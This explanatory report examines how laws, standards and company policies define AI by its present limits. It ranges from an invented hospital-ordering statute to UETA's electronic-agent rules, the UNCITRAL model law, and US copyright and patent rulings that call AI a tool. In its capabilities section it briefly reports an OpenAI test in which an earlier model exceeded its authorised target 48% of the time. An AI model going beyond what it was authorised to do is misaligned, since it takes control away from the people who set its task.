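# Laws, standards and company policies that define AI by what it can do today

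## What does it mean to define AI by what it can do today?

Laws, technical standards and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) have to state which systems they apply to. Many do this by describing what AI systems can and cannot do at the time of writing. For example, some describe AI as a tool, as pursuing only the objectives that people set for it, or as unable to act without an operator. A limit-based definition is one that relies on something AI systems cannot do when it is written. AI systems gain abilities quickly, so a rule based on such a definition can end up covering the wrong systems, or the reason for the rule may no longer apply, even if its text stays the same.

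Suppose a legislature regulates how public hospitals buy medicines, and defines AI as software that "makes recommendations to a person who decides". Every hospital that uses AI must keep a log of the recommendations and test the software each year for errors. The definition is accurate when the law passes. The software reads the stock levels and suggests an order of 400 vials of insulin, and a pharmacist accepts or changes the suggestion. Two years later, the vendor ships an update that lets the software place the order itself. On a plain reading of the law, the software is no longer AI, because it doesn't make recommendations to a person who decides. The hospital may therefore stop logging and testing it, even though a mistake can now reach the supplier without a pharmacist checking the order. A hospital that kept the older, weaker program must still do both.

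A judge might preserve the law's intended effect, despite its wording, by treating the pharmacist who switched on the software as the person who decides. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the law scholar Lyria Bennett Moses recommended this kind of reading for cases about new technology. But until a case reaches court, neither the hospital nor the vendor knows which duties apply.

### Five kinds of sentence

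Some sentences about AI still hold after AI gains a new ability and others do not, even when their wording is nearly the same. One way to tell them apart is to suppose that the missing ability appears tomorrow and ask whether this would change the rule's scope (the systems or people it covers), change its result (what it requires or decides in a given case), or only make its stated reason false. The table applies this test to five invented examples.

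| Kind of sentence | Example | If the missing ability appears |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claim about current systems | "Chatbots cannot place orders." | The claim becomes false. A rule that rests on it stays in force without its stated reason. |
| Definition that sets a law's scope | "AI means software that makes recommendations to a person who decides." | The scope changes: systems with the new ability drop out. |
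| Legal characterisation | "An AI system is a tool of the person who uses it." | The scope stays. The result may change, depending on how a court reads "tool". |
| Status rule | "Only natural persons can be inventors." | Scope and result both stay. The reason may become false. |
| Threshold | "Developers must register any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations." | The scope stays where the number puts it, even if smaller models gain the ability. |

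The legal characterisation of AI as a "tool" is the hardest of these to classify because the word has two meanings. It can describe how a system behaves, a description that becomes doubtful as the system's autonomy (the degree to which it acts without human involvement) grows. It can also assign responsibility for the system's acts, and in that sense it can apply to a system of any ability. For example, if "tool" means only that the owner pays for the damage, a program that negotiates contracts can be a tool just as a hammer is.

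A status rule depends on what kind of entity something is, regardless of its abilities. Software that designs a new drug is no closer to being a natural person than software that sorts a mailing list. If the legislature adopted the rule because it believed that machines could not invent, the rule will give the same answers even if that belief proves false. A compute threshold, which counts the arithmetic operations used in training, has a different weakness. It doesn't mention any ability, but drafters usually choose the number as a stand-in for one. If developers later reach the same ability with less computation, models that have it can fall below the threshold.

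The test is a narrower version of one step in a procedure that Bennett Moses proposed for law reform bodies. In that step, the reformer identifies each rule's goal and checks whether the rule serves it partly because some new thing does not yet exist. The test depends on a distinction that David Friedman drew earlier in *Does Technology Require New Law?* (2001). Technology can change the facts that justify a rule, and it can also change the facts behind a law's unstated assumptions, which leaves legal categories obsolete or "even meaningless". The hospital law has the second problem because its category of AI assumes there is a person at the end of the process.

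### When a rule and its purpose come apart

Lawyers have standard terms for the hospital's problem. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) includes them in a list of requirements for legal definitions. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulating, given the regulation's aim, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. Bennett Moses illustrates both faults with a stock example from legal theory, the rule "no vehicles in the park", which is meant to keep out noise and pollution. The rule excludes an imaginary "bubble car" that is silent and clean and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, but arguably admits a "hover car" that flies noisily over the lawns without driving through them.

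Drafters could avoid this by enacting the purpose itself and banning disturbing noise. They often choose not to, because a ban on vehicles is easier to obey and enforce. In exchange for that clarity, they accept some mismatch between the rule and its purpose at the start. Bennett Moses argues that new technology changes this trade-off by adding mismatches that nobody considered.

The same wish for clarity leads drafters towards defining AI by its current limits. In 2017 the New York City Council created a task force on the city's "automated decision systems". *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) reports that a city agency objected that the proposed definition might include spreadsheet formulas, and that after eighteen months the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems should be subject to oversight. Listing specific things that AI does is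 an obvious way to exclude spreadsheets. O'Shaughnessy warns that definitions built on specific technical abilities "will quickly become outmoded" unless they address very specific policy problems, while definitions that compare machines with human intelligence easily cover new techniques but give courts little precision.

Schuett was less worried about definitions becoming outdated. He judged the existing definitions of AI flexible enough, partly because some had lasted for decades, and found their main faults to be over-inclusiveness and vagueness. The two views conflict less than they seem to. Many of the definitions Schuett surveyed came from computer scientists and philosophers, and the survival of a textbook definition is weak evidence that a statutory one would last, because nobody's legal obligations depend on a textbook. Schuett also required that a legal definition contain only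 elements unlikely to change in the foreseeable future, a requirement that "a person who decides" would not have met.

Bennett Moses traces four legal problems to technological change, with examples from railways to in vitro fertilisation. One is poor targeting, where a law covers too much or too little. Another is that a new technology may need a special law of its own, such as a cap on what hospital software may spend without approval. A third is that the technology may make existing law uncertain. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother, so a rule about "the mother" needed no definition. Afterwards, the word could refer to either of two women. "Decides" can become ambiguous in the same way, since it could refer to the pharmacist who sets the monthly budget or to the software that picks the supplier.

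The fourth is obsolescence, where the premise behind a rule no longer holds. An 1872 California statute conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent had fathered her child, apparently because nobody could reliably show otherwise. Courts began to hear blood-test evidence in the 1930s, but California did not change the rule to let it rebut the presumption until 1980. For about half a century, the rule's scope and result stayed the same while the reason for it grew weaker.

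Such delay can do serious harm. In 1842 an American court put the risk of injury on railway workers, partly because it thought this was the best way to keep everyone safe. Power brakes and automatic couplers later put the companies in a better position than the workers to prevent accidents, but the old rule gave the companies little incentive to fit the equipment. Bennett Moses reports that only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars in the United States in 1890 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress withdrew the companies' defence for trains without the required devices.

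In Bennett Moses's view, lawmakers in such cases can fairly be criticized for being slow, but not for making an error. Defining terms can reduce ordinary vagueness, but it cannot remove uncertainty that comes from inventions nobody foresaw. This excuse is weaker for a limit-based definition, because whoever wrote "to a person who decides" had identified the fact that might later change and put it in the text.

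Some scholars want legislatures to write fewer such laws. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that laws made for one technology replace long-standing principles with brittle rules, and that the general tools of the common law, which judges build case by case, serve better. Common-law rules do adapt more easily than statutes, but they can also become rigid because judges tend to place a new thing in an old category without thinking through the consequences, as Bennett Moses notes. Judges could do this with AI by classifying it as a tool. Other lawyers favor technology neutrality, the principle that law should regulate effects or functions rather than name particular technologies.

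### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for a technology to settle down before defining it can make the technology harder to control, for a reason that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained in 1980. Early on, when a technology is still easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote from his book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it at scale and build it into economic and social life, and by then much else depends on it.

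AI makes the early half of the dilemma harder. Ojanen (2025) writes in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* that larger models can show abilities no one explicitly programmed, and so outgrow the purpose their makers had in mind. Someone drafting a rule at that stage has little to go on except what systems do now, so the natural result is a definition based on AI's current limits. The later half of the dilemma then applies to the definition as well as the technology, because firms arrange their products and contracts around the wording and come to have an interest in keeping it.

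Authors who cite the dilemma often leave out Collingridge's remedies. Genus and Stirling complain that he is cited far more than he is read, and point to the remedies he proposed, which include keeping options open and preferring decisions that people can later correct. Legislators and companies can make a rule correctable in several ways. A review clause requires an authority to re-examine a rule at set times while the rule stays in force. Under a sunset clause, the rule expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A capability trigger names an ability in advance and attaches further duties to any model that acquires it, so the drafter intends the result to change when a model gains that ability. A delegated power lets an executive body change part of a law, such as a threshold, without a new statute.

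When a law delegates power to an agency, the law's definitions limit that power. Bennett Moses observes that an agency with power to regulate the safety of "vehicles" has no authority over other means of travel. By the same logic, a health ministry with power to update the duties for "AI", as the hospital law defines it, could not set duties for software that places orders.

### What AI systems could do by late 2026

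How outdated a limit-based definition is depends on what AI systems can do now. The most common measure for software work is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long each task in a collection takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the figure measures task difficulty, not how long a model can run by itself, and that the tasks are cleaner and better specified than most paid work.

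In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, then deciding by March that the forecasts had been much too conservative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, used a new collection of much longer tasks and reported that capabilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Leading models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, so the working week is approximate.

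These systems can also act as AI agents, which use software or other tools to take a series of actions towards a goal without approval of each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model launched in September 2026, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and installing software among the jobs the model can do. Those abilities would be enough for the hospital's ordering program. Latent.Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), after extensive early use, that the model could send work to subordinate agents, direct them and evaluate their output. It also reported that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

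Agents do not always keep to the objectives people give them. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards of the released product, while GPT-6 Astra never did in this test. Before its launch, GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. It also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems.

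AI models did less well on work without a checkable answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. METR (2026) found Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Faisal reports an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate time horizons on everyday work at an 80% success rate. His estimates were about nine minutes for Google and sixteen for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

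The limits of AI's judgment also change over time. When METR asked models to design evaluations that its own staff could use, every model scored "clearly below the bar". A year later METR still found none of the designs good enough, but by November 2026 it placed Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

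## How has contract law's view of software as a tool coped with AI agents?

Contract law had to deal with software that acts alone long before chatbots. By the 1990s, companies' computers were ordering parts from one another, and websites could accept orders without an employee's involvement. Lawyers traditionally explain a contract as an agreement between people, so they had to show how a company could owe money under a deal that nobody there had seen. In the United States, they treated the software as a tool and its acts as those of whoever used it.

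That answer appears in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for states to enact. Every state except New York has enacted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. The Act removes obstacles to electronic deals, such as rules that require paper, and leaves ordinary contract law unchanged. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) covers similar ground and generally gives way to the uniform Act in states that have adopted it.

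### What the Act provides

Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual". The commissioners gave the example of a car maker whose computer sends an order to a supplier when its data fall within pre-programmed limits. The supplier's computer checks the order against its own limits and processes the shipment. The definition depends on whether a person reviewed the action, not on what software cannot do, so software stays within its scope as it becomes more capable.

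Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or saw the terms. A person and an electronic agent can also form one, such as when a customer clicks a button on a shop's website. According to the official comment, nobody needs to intend the deal when it forms, because "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine".

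Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as an order, to a person if it was that person's act, and the comment includes acts by the person's human and electronic agents. The commissioners wanted to prevent anyone from attributing an order to the machine itself. E-SIGN is less definite. It recognises contracts made through electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and Baker McKenzie's *Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026) points out that this leaves courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate.

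### Comment 5 and its prediction

The Act's assumptions about the limits of software are in its official comments, which courts can consult but don't have to follow. Comment 5 to section 2 legally characterises an electronic agent as a machine and limits the term to "a tool function". Under the comment, whoever uses a tool is therefore generally responsible for the results. The comment bases this on a factual claim about machines, that "the tool has no independent volition of its own".

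In the comment, the commissioners conceded that an electronic agent differs from an ordinary tool. Once someone has activated it, it can start a deal or respond to another party without further attention from that person, though only "within the parameters of its programming". They acknowledged that this limit was an assumption, and thought it conceivable that agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically" would appear within the Act's useful life. Their description of such agents came from a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison about hypothetical computers that learn from experience, modify their own programs and devise new instructions. If such agents did appear, the commissioners wrote, courts "may construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly".

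Current AI agents fit much of this description. They plan their own steps and write and run code, though they don't usually rewrite their underlying models while they shop.

The invitation to the courts is narrower than it looks, because the definition's wording doesn't exclude autonomous agents. A court would need to reinterpret the definition only if it had first taken "tool function" as a limit on it. The invitation would then let the court keep autonomous agents within the Act. It doesn't cover what should follow, such as whether the user is still responsible for everything the agent does, or whose intention counts when the agent does something nobody chose.

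### A cheap flight in the wrong week

Suppose Ana has given a shopping agent her card details and permission to buy things for her. She tells it to find a cheap flight to Denver for her sister's wedding. The agent looks for the date in her email, finds a message sent before the wedding was rescheduled, and pays $240 for a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week. The airline's website accepts the booking automatically.

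Under the Act, Ana has almost certainly bought the ticket. Her agent and the airline's booking system are both electronic agents, so section 14 lets them form a contract without a person seeing it, and section 9 makes the booking her act. The Act applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances.

It is harder to say whose intention the booking expresses. According to the comment on section 14, intention comes from programming and use. The car maker in the commissioners' example set the limits and ran the computer. In Ana's case, the developer programmed the agent and she used it, but neither chose the week.

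Section 10, on errors, provides three ways to undo a purchase. The first applies if the parties agreed on a security procedure to detect errors, such as a code that confirms the travel dates. If only one party followed the procedure, that party can undo the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it. Ana and the airline had no such procedure. If they had, and her agent had skipped it, the airline, not Ana, could have cancelled.

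The second route protects individuals who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If Ana had typed the wrong date into the airline's website herself, and the site had given her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she could have cancelled. She would have had to notify the airline promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the ticket, and not have benefited from the ticket. But her own agent made the error. In their comment, the commissioners limited this rule to human error and called an electronic agent's mistake a "system error", which falls under the first or third route.

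Some guides to the Act describe this protection more broadly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says individuals may avoid a shopping agent's transactions if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) also describes a user's right to reverse the agent's transactions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) is closer to the text, describing relief for an individual who makes an error while interacting with an electronic agent. To help Ana, a court would have to find that she made the error about the week herself while dealing with someone else's agent.

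The third route is the general law of mistake, which sometimes lets a mistaken party avoid a contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. But a booking for an ordinary week would not have alerted the airline. Unless the fare conditions or consumer law give her a refund, Ana will probably have to pay.

She might then try to recover the money from the agent's developer. Proskauer expects such disputes to be decided mainly by the developer's terms of service, and reports that the terms of early AI agent devices disclaimed responsibility for what the products did. But a court may refuse to enforce terms that are too well hidden or grossly unfair.

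### Does the rule need a tool without a will?

Comment 5 makes users responsible because tools have no volition. Proskauer objects that the Act doesn't contemplate an AI tool autonomous enough for some of its actions to result from its own intent. But the rule doesn't depend on tools lacking volition. The comment on section 9 deals with electronic agents in the same sentence that attributes human agents' acts to the people they work for. An employee who sends a purchase order has a will, and the employer still has to pay.

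Better reasons for the rule are that the user chose to deploy the agent, benefits from it and can limit what it spends, while the seller sees only an order. These reasons apply however capable the agent is. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* similarly argues that courts can decide whether a transaction binds someone without settling whether a machine has consciousness or intent. California has gone further by barring the defence that an AI system acted autonomously.

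The comparison with employees also shows where the tool rule may be too harsh. Under agency law, which governs people who act for others, an agent can generally bind the person they represent only if the agent had authority or appeared to the other side to have it. The tool rule has no such limit. If a human assistant with permission to book flights leased a car for three years in Ana's name, she could dispute the assistant's authority. If her shopping agent signed the same lease, section 9 would seem to make it her act. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic Commerce* suggests applying agency law to AI as one way to adapt, although *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* considers it uncertain how agency doctrines will adjust. Agency law also assumes that an agent who exceeds their authority can be sued, and software can't be.

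A more serious objection concerns intention. The car maker's staff had decided in advance when the computer should order parts, so each order carried out a person's choice. No one had made such a choice about Ana's ticket. Proskauer adds that the comment on section 14 doesn't define programming, and seems to rest on the assumption that a machine's programmers and users want roughly the same thing. But a developer could design a shopping agent to favour a partner's store even when its prices are higher.

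The objection is weaker than it seems when the question is whether a contract exists. The commissioners' comment on the word "agreement" quotes the standard definition, "a manifestation of mutual assent", which is about what the parties show each other. The airline saw a completed booking with a valid card. Ana also intended, in a general way, to be bound by what her agent bought.

The objection is stronger once Ana tries to get out of the contract. Under the law of mistake, courts usually consider what a party wrongly believed when the contract was made, and Ana had no belief about this ticket because she didn't know it existed. A court could say that she wrongly assumed her agent would pick the right week, or that she took that risk by letting it choose. The Act leaves this question to other law, which developed around people who knew what they were signing.

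Scholars and practitioners disagree about how serious such gaps are. Stanford Law School's *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems* starts from the hypothesis that lawyers can easily use existing provisions to address many of the problems AI agents raise. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman explain why they think the legal system is unprepared. Judging by the Act's text, the Stanford hypothesis looks right about how contracts are formed and attributed, but McCormack and Hoffman have a stronger case on errors.

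Commercial practice has so far kept many of these errors from becoming lawsuits. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) found current safeguards fairly robust, because an agent acting on a vague instruction still has to get through logins and payment checks. These would stop a purchase above Ana's credit limit, but not a $240 ticket for the wrong week. A confirmation prompt might catch that mistake, and the Future of Privacy Forum lists such prompts among the measures providers use. Proskauer warns that users who get used to their agents may approve purchases without checking them.

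### Has any court reread the definition?

No court appears to have acted on the invitation in comment 5. The closest American decision is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued in August 2026. It concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, rather than contracts. Perplexity offers a browser assistant that can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. A lower court had ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers.

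The court's reasoning depended on how the assistant worked. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the customer's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. All communication with Amazon passes through the customer's computer, so the court held that the customer had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, quotes the court as saying that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court also found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents.

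The decision supports the tool view only in part. It was a preliminary ruling, and it left open contract claims, including claims that an agent had breached a website's terms of service. The court also noted that the result might be different for an agent that has more autonomy or communicates more directly with a website's servers. A different result would move responsibility from the user to the AI company, a possibility that comment 5 doesn't mention.

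Elsewhere, litigants have argued that software was more than a tool. Gilbert + Tobin report that Air Canada tried to escape liability for its chatbot by calling it "a separate legal entity", but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website. *Quoine v B2C2* was a Singapore case about cryptocurrency trades that software had made at roughly 250 times the market price. The trading platform, Quoine, argued that the software's knowledge should count as its user's. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known. That approach suits software whose programmer wrote the rule that set the price, but it would be little use in Ana's case, because no programmer knew anything about her flight.

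The body that drafted the Act, now called the Uniform Law Commission, doesn't appear to be revising the definition. Its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* announced seven committees, none of them on electronic agents. The only AI committee in its *Study Committees* list concerns state governments' use of AI.

### The UNCITRAL model law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting directly addresses unexpected actions by automated systems. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted it in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to states that December. It has no force until a legislature enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a new Commonwealth text meant to help member states adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL laws.

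The model law drops the assumption that software follows preset programming. It covers any computer system that can act without needing human review, including "non-deterministic" systems, which may produce different outputs from the same input. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and nobody can avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

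The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law still calls automated systems "tools with no independent will or legal personality". It explains that the drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because it might imply that systems have a will. They also considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind when a system acts, perhaps from the system's design and the circumstances of its use. They left it out because national laws and circumstances vary too much, so judges must decide which factors matter.

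Article 8 deals with unexpected actions, but it is optional because many of the drafters thought existing law could handle them. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. A user who successfully invokes the article could deny that a contract exists.

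Ana might meet the first condition. The test is objective, but information she received about the system may count, so a warning that the agent sometimes misreads dates could weaken her case. She would probably fail the second condition, because the airline had no sign that she wanted to fly in a different week. Her case would be stronger if the agent had sent the airline her instructions, including the correct wedding date, with the booking. A court would then have to decide whether an airline "knows" what only its booking software has received. Some payment protocols already let an agent send a seller the limits of its authority.

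## Why do copyright and patent offices still call AI a tool?

Copyright protects original works such as books, pictures and music, and a patent gives its owner control over an invention for a limited time. In the United States, copyright requires a human author and a patent requires a human inventor. The Copyright Office registers works, and the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) grants patents. When software generates a picture or designs a drug, officials at these agencies have to decide whether any person did enough to count as the author or inventor.

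Both agencies call AI a tool, as the drafters of the electronic-agent rules did, but with a different effect. In contract law, the label means the software's acts count as the user's. In copyright and patent law, people don't own rights in something merely because their tool produced it. They must have supplied the creative or inventive part themselves, and if nobody did, no rights exist.

### The 1965 question and the 1978 answer

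In his report for 1965, Abraham Kaminstein, the head of the Copyright Office, wrote that the crucial question about works made with computers was whether the work was basically a person's, "with the computer merely being an assisting instrument", or whether a machine had conceived and executed its creative elements. Officials can ask this about software of any ability, because the question is about how someone made a particular work. Barbara Ringer, then the Office's chief examiner, added that the Office could not refuse to register a work merely because its author had used a computer.

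In 1974 Congress set up the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) to study this and other problems. Its 1978 *Final Report* answered Kaminstein's question with a factual claim about computers. The report compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter and called it "an inert instrument" that does only what a person directs, in the way the person directs. CONTU saw no reasonable basis for thinking that a computer contributes authorship, so it considered the computer's user to be the author.

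CONTU noted that AI able to create works independently had "not yet come to pass". It had also received advice that this was too speculative to consider, and cited a letter from John McCarthy, the director of Stanford University's AI laboratory.

The claim was already a little strained in 1978. One of CONTU's examples was a program that selects notes and arranges them into a composition. The person running the program doesn't choose each note, so much of the direction has to come from whoever wrote the program. Yet CONTU also held that writing a program is entirely separate from authorship of the works people make with it.

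The commissioners admitted that nobody could predict how computers would change creative work. They recommended only that Congress and the Copyright Office "continuously monitor" the effects, and that the Office report to Congress if new legislation seemed necessary. They set no date for a review and named no ability that would show the "inert instrument" description was no longer accurate. The Office began its broad initiative on AI in 2023, 45 years later.

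### Why prompts give too little control

That initiative drew more than 10,000 public comments. In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2*, which concluded that existing law could deal with AI-generated material. It also concluded that, "given current generally available technology", prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output.

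Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but leaves the idea free for everyone to use. For example, a cat reading a newspaper is an idea, while the cat's pose, its markings and the light on its fur are expression. In the Copyright Office's view, a prompt gives instructions that convey ideas, and the AI system determines most of the expression.

Courts had already considered how much control a person needs to be an author when someone else carries out the work. In one case, a court held that a charity was not an author of a sculpture it had commissioned, even though it gave the artist detailed suggestions. In another, a man gave a printer detailed directions for rescaling and printing a collection of maps. He was the author because the printer's part was "rote or mechanical transcription". The Copyright Office concluded that current AI systems do much more than transcribe.

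The Copyright Office tested this by asking Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt, and it showed an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office entered the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

Some commenters argued that a user gains control by revising a prompt many times. A publishers' association compared this to a painter who keeps working on a canvas until it matches the picture in mind. The Office replied that each new prompt only produces another result by chance, and that copyright rewards originality, regardless of the work involved. Choosing the best result does not make someone an author either. The law professor Daniel Gervais gave the example of a shopper who wants a picture of an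 elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery. Three other law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, thought that a user could be the author if the prompt was detailed enough for the output to reflect the user's own conception.

In 1978, CONTU considered the user the author because the computer did only what it was told. The Office reversed that reasoning in 2025, when it concluded that a person who prompts an AI system is not the author because the system does things that nobody told it to do. The word "tool" remained in use because it no longer describes how the machine behaves.

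People can still own what they contribute. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses and had an AI system turn it into a realistic image. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the parts of the drawing that remained visible in the result. It also accepts claims to a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated material, and by January 2025 it had registered hundreds of works containing such material.

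### Would better models give users more control or less?

The conclusion about prompts is limit-based because it depends on what AI systems could do in January 2025. The Office promised to keep watching the technology and acknowledged that progress could weaken or strengthen its conclusion. It may have to decide differently if users gain more control over the details, but the case against treating the user as the author becomes stronger if systems do more of the work automatically, for example by rewriting prompts to improve the results.

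A better AI model can give users more control over their work and also make it easier to leave the decisions to the software. Suppose an illustrator writes forty instructions for a book cover, specifying the figure's pose, the angle of the light and the color of each object. An older model missed ten of them, but a better one follows all forty. She then types only "make a poster for a jazz festival", and the better model chooses a style, drafts twenty versions and delivers the one it rates highest.

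Even for the cover, a model that follows instructions more closely may not make the person prompting it the author. A good human illustrator can follow forty instructions, and writing them doesn't make the client the author. The Office's reasoning would require the model's contribution to become as mechanical as the map printer's. But people use these systems largely because they fill in what the prompt leaves out, and the Office observed that a fully controlled system would raise questions about what AI adds to creative work. The conclusion is therefore probably less temporary than the words "current generally available technology" suggest, and much better models could leave most people who write prompts in the same legal position.

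The clearest exception would be a prompt that already contains the expression. The Motion Picture Association predicted that prompts might become so detailed that they supply the substance of the output.

A lawsuit is testing the Office's view. Jason Allen used as many as 600 prompts in the image generator Midjourney to make a picture, according to Knowing Machines' *Registration of “Théâtre D’opéra Spatial”*. The picture won a digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Office refused to register it because Allen would not exclude the AI-generated material from his claim, and he asked a federal court in Colorado to overturn the refusal. In January 2026 the Office asked the court to uphold it, arguing that the dispute is about human authorship, not hostility to AI, as The Fashion Law reports in *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*.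 The case was still undecided in July 2026, when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test*. A decision based on how much control Midjourney gave Allen in 2022 would be a poor guide to newer systems.

### The Thaler cases

The rule that a machine cannot be an author or inventor has a firmer basis. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged it in both fields by naming his own software as the creator. In 2019 he applied to register a picture, listing his "Creativity Machine" as the author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

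The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", but the judges held that its other provisions, taken together, describe a human being. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, and so must be able to own property. The copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and certain rights pass to a widow, widower or children. The judges did not treat any single feature as essential. In the nineteenth century, for example, copyright protected books by married women even though the law barred these women from owning the copyright.

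This is a status rule, although two of the court's supporting remarks describe limits of machines. The court said that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything". It also said that they don't respond to economic incentives, so Thaler had not shown that excluding them as authors would lead to fewer original works. The rule would still hold if either remark became false. The judges imagined creative machines that do respond to incentives, mentioning the android Data from *Star Trek*, and left them to Congress and the Copyright Office.

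The opinion also quotes CONTU's description of the computer as an "inert instrument." The judges used it as evidence of what "author" meant when Congress passed the Act in 1976, although CONTU reported two years later. The description was a claim about the machines of the 1970s, and for this purpose it doesn't have to be true of today's computers. The court said only Congress should change the statute.

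Thaler asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In its *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026), the Department of Justice argued that the case raised only the question of whether a machine can be the author. It also described the Copyright Office's finding on prompts, which was a year old, as based on "then-current technology". On 2 March 2026, the Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

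In *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), the law firm Faegre Drinker treats it as apparently settled that a machine cannot be an author, and asks how much a person has to contribute. A Wolters Kluwer commentary, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, supports the D.C. Circuit's ruling but describes its likely practical effect as "thin". An applicant can avoid Thaler's problem by naming a person as the author instead of a machine, although the Copyright Office may then ask what that person did.

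Thaler had already lost on patents. He filed two applications that named DABUS, another of his AI systems, as the only inventor. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, rejected them in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The law was clearer than in the copyright case, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries August 10, 2022* quotes the court's finding of "no ambiguity". The Supreme Court declined to hear the patent case in 2023.

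In its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), the USPTO said the decisions against Thaler were "not a recognition of any limits" on present or future AI. It accepted that an AI system may do things that would make a human an inventor, but the statute reserves that title for people.

### How the Patent Office changed its test

*Thaler v. Vidal* left open what happens when a person uses AI and claims the invention as their own. American courts decide who invented something by asking who conceived it. Conception means forming in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be a specific solution, not just a goal or research plan, and clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make the invention without extensive research. Making the invention work, which lawyers call "reduction to practice", does not by itself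 make someone an inventor.

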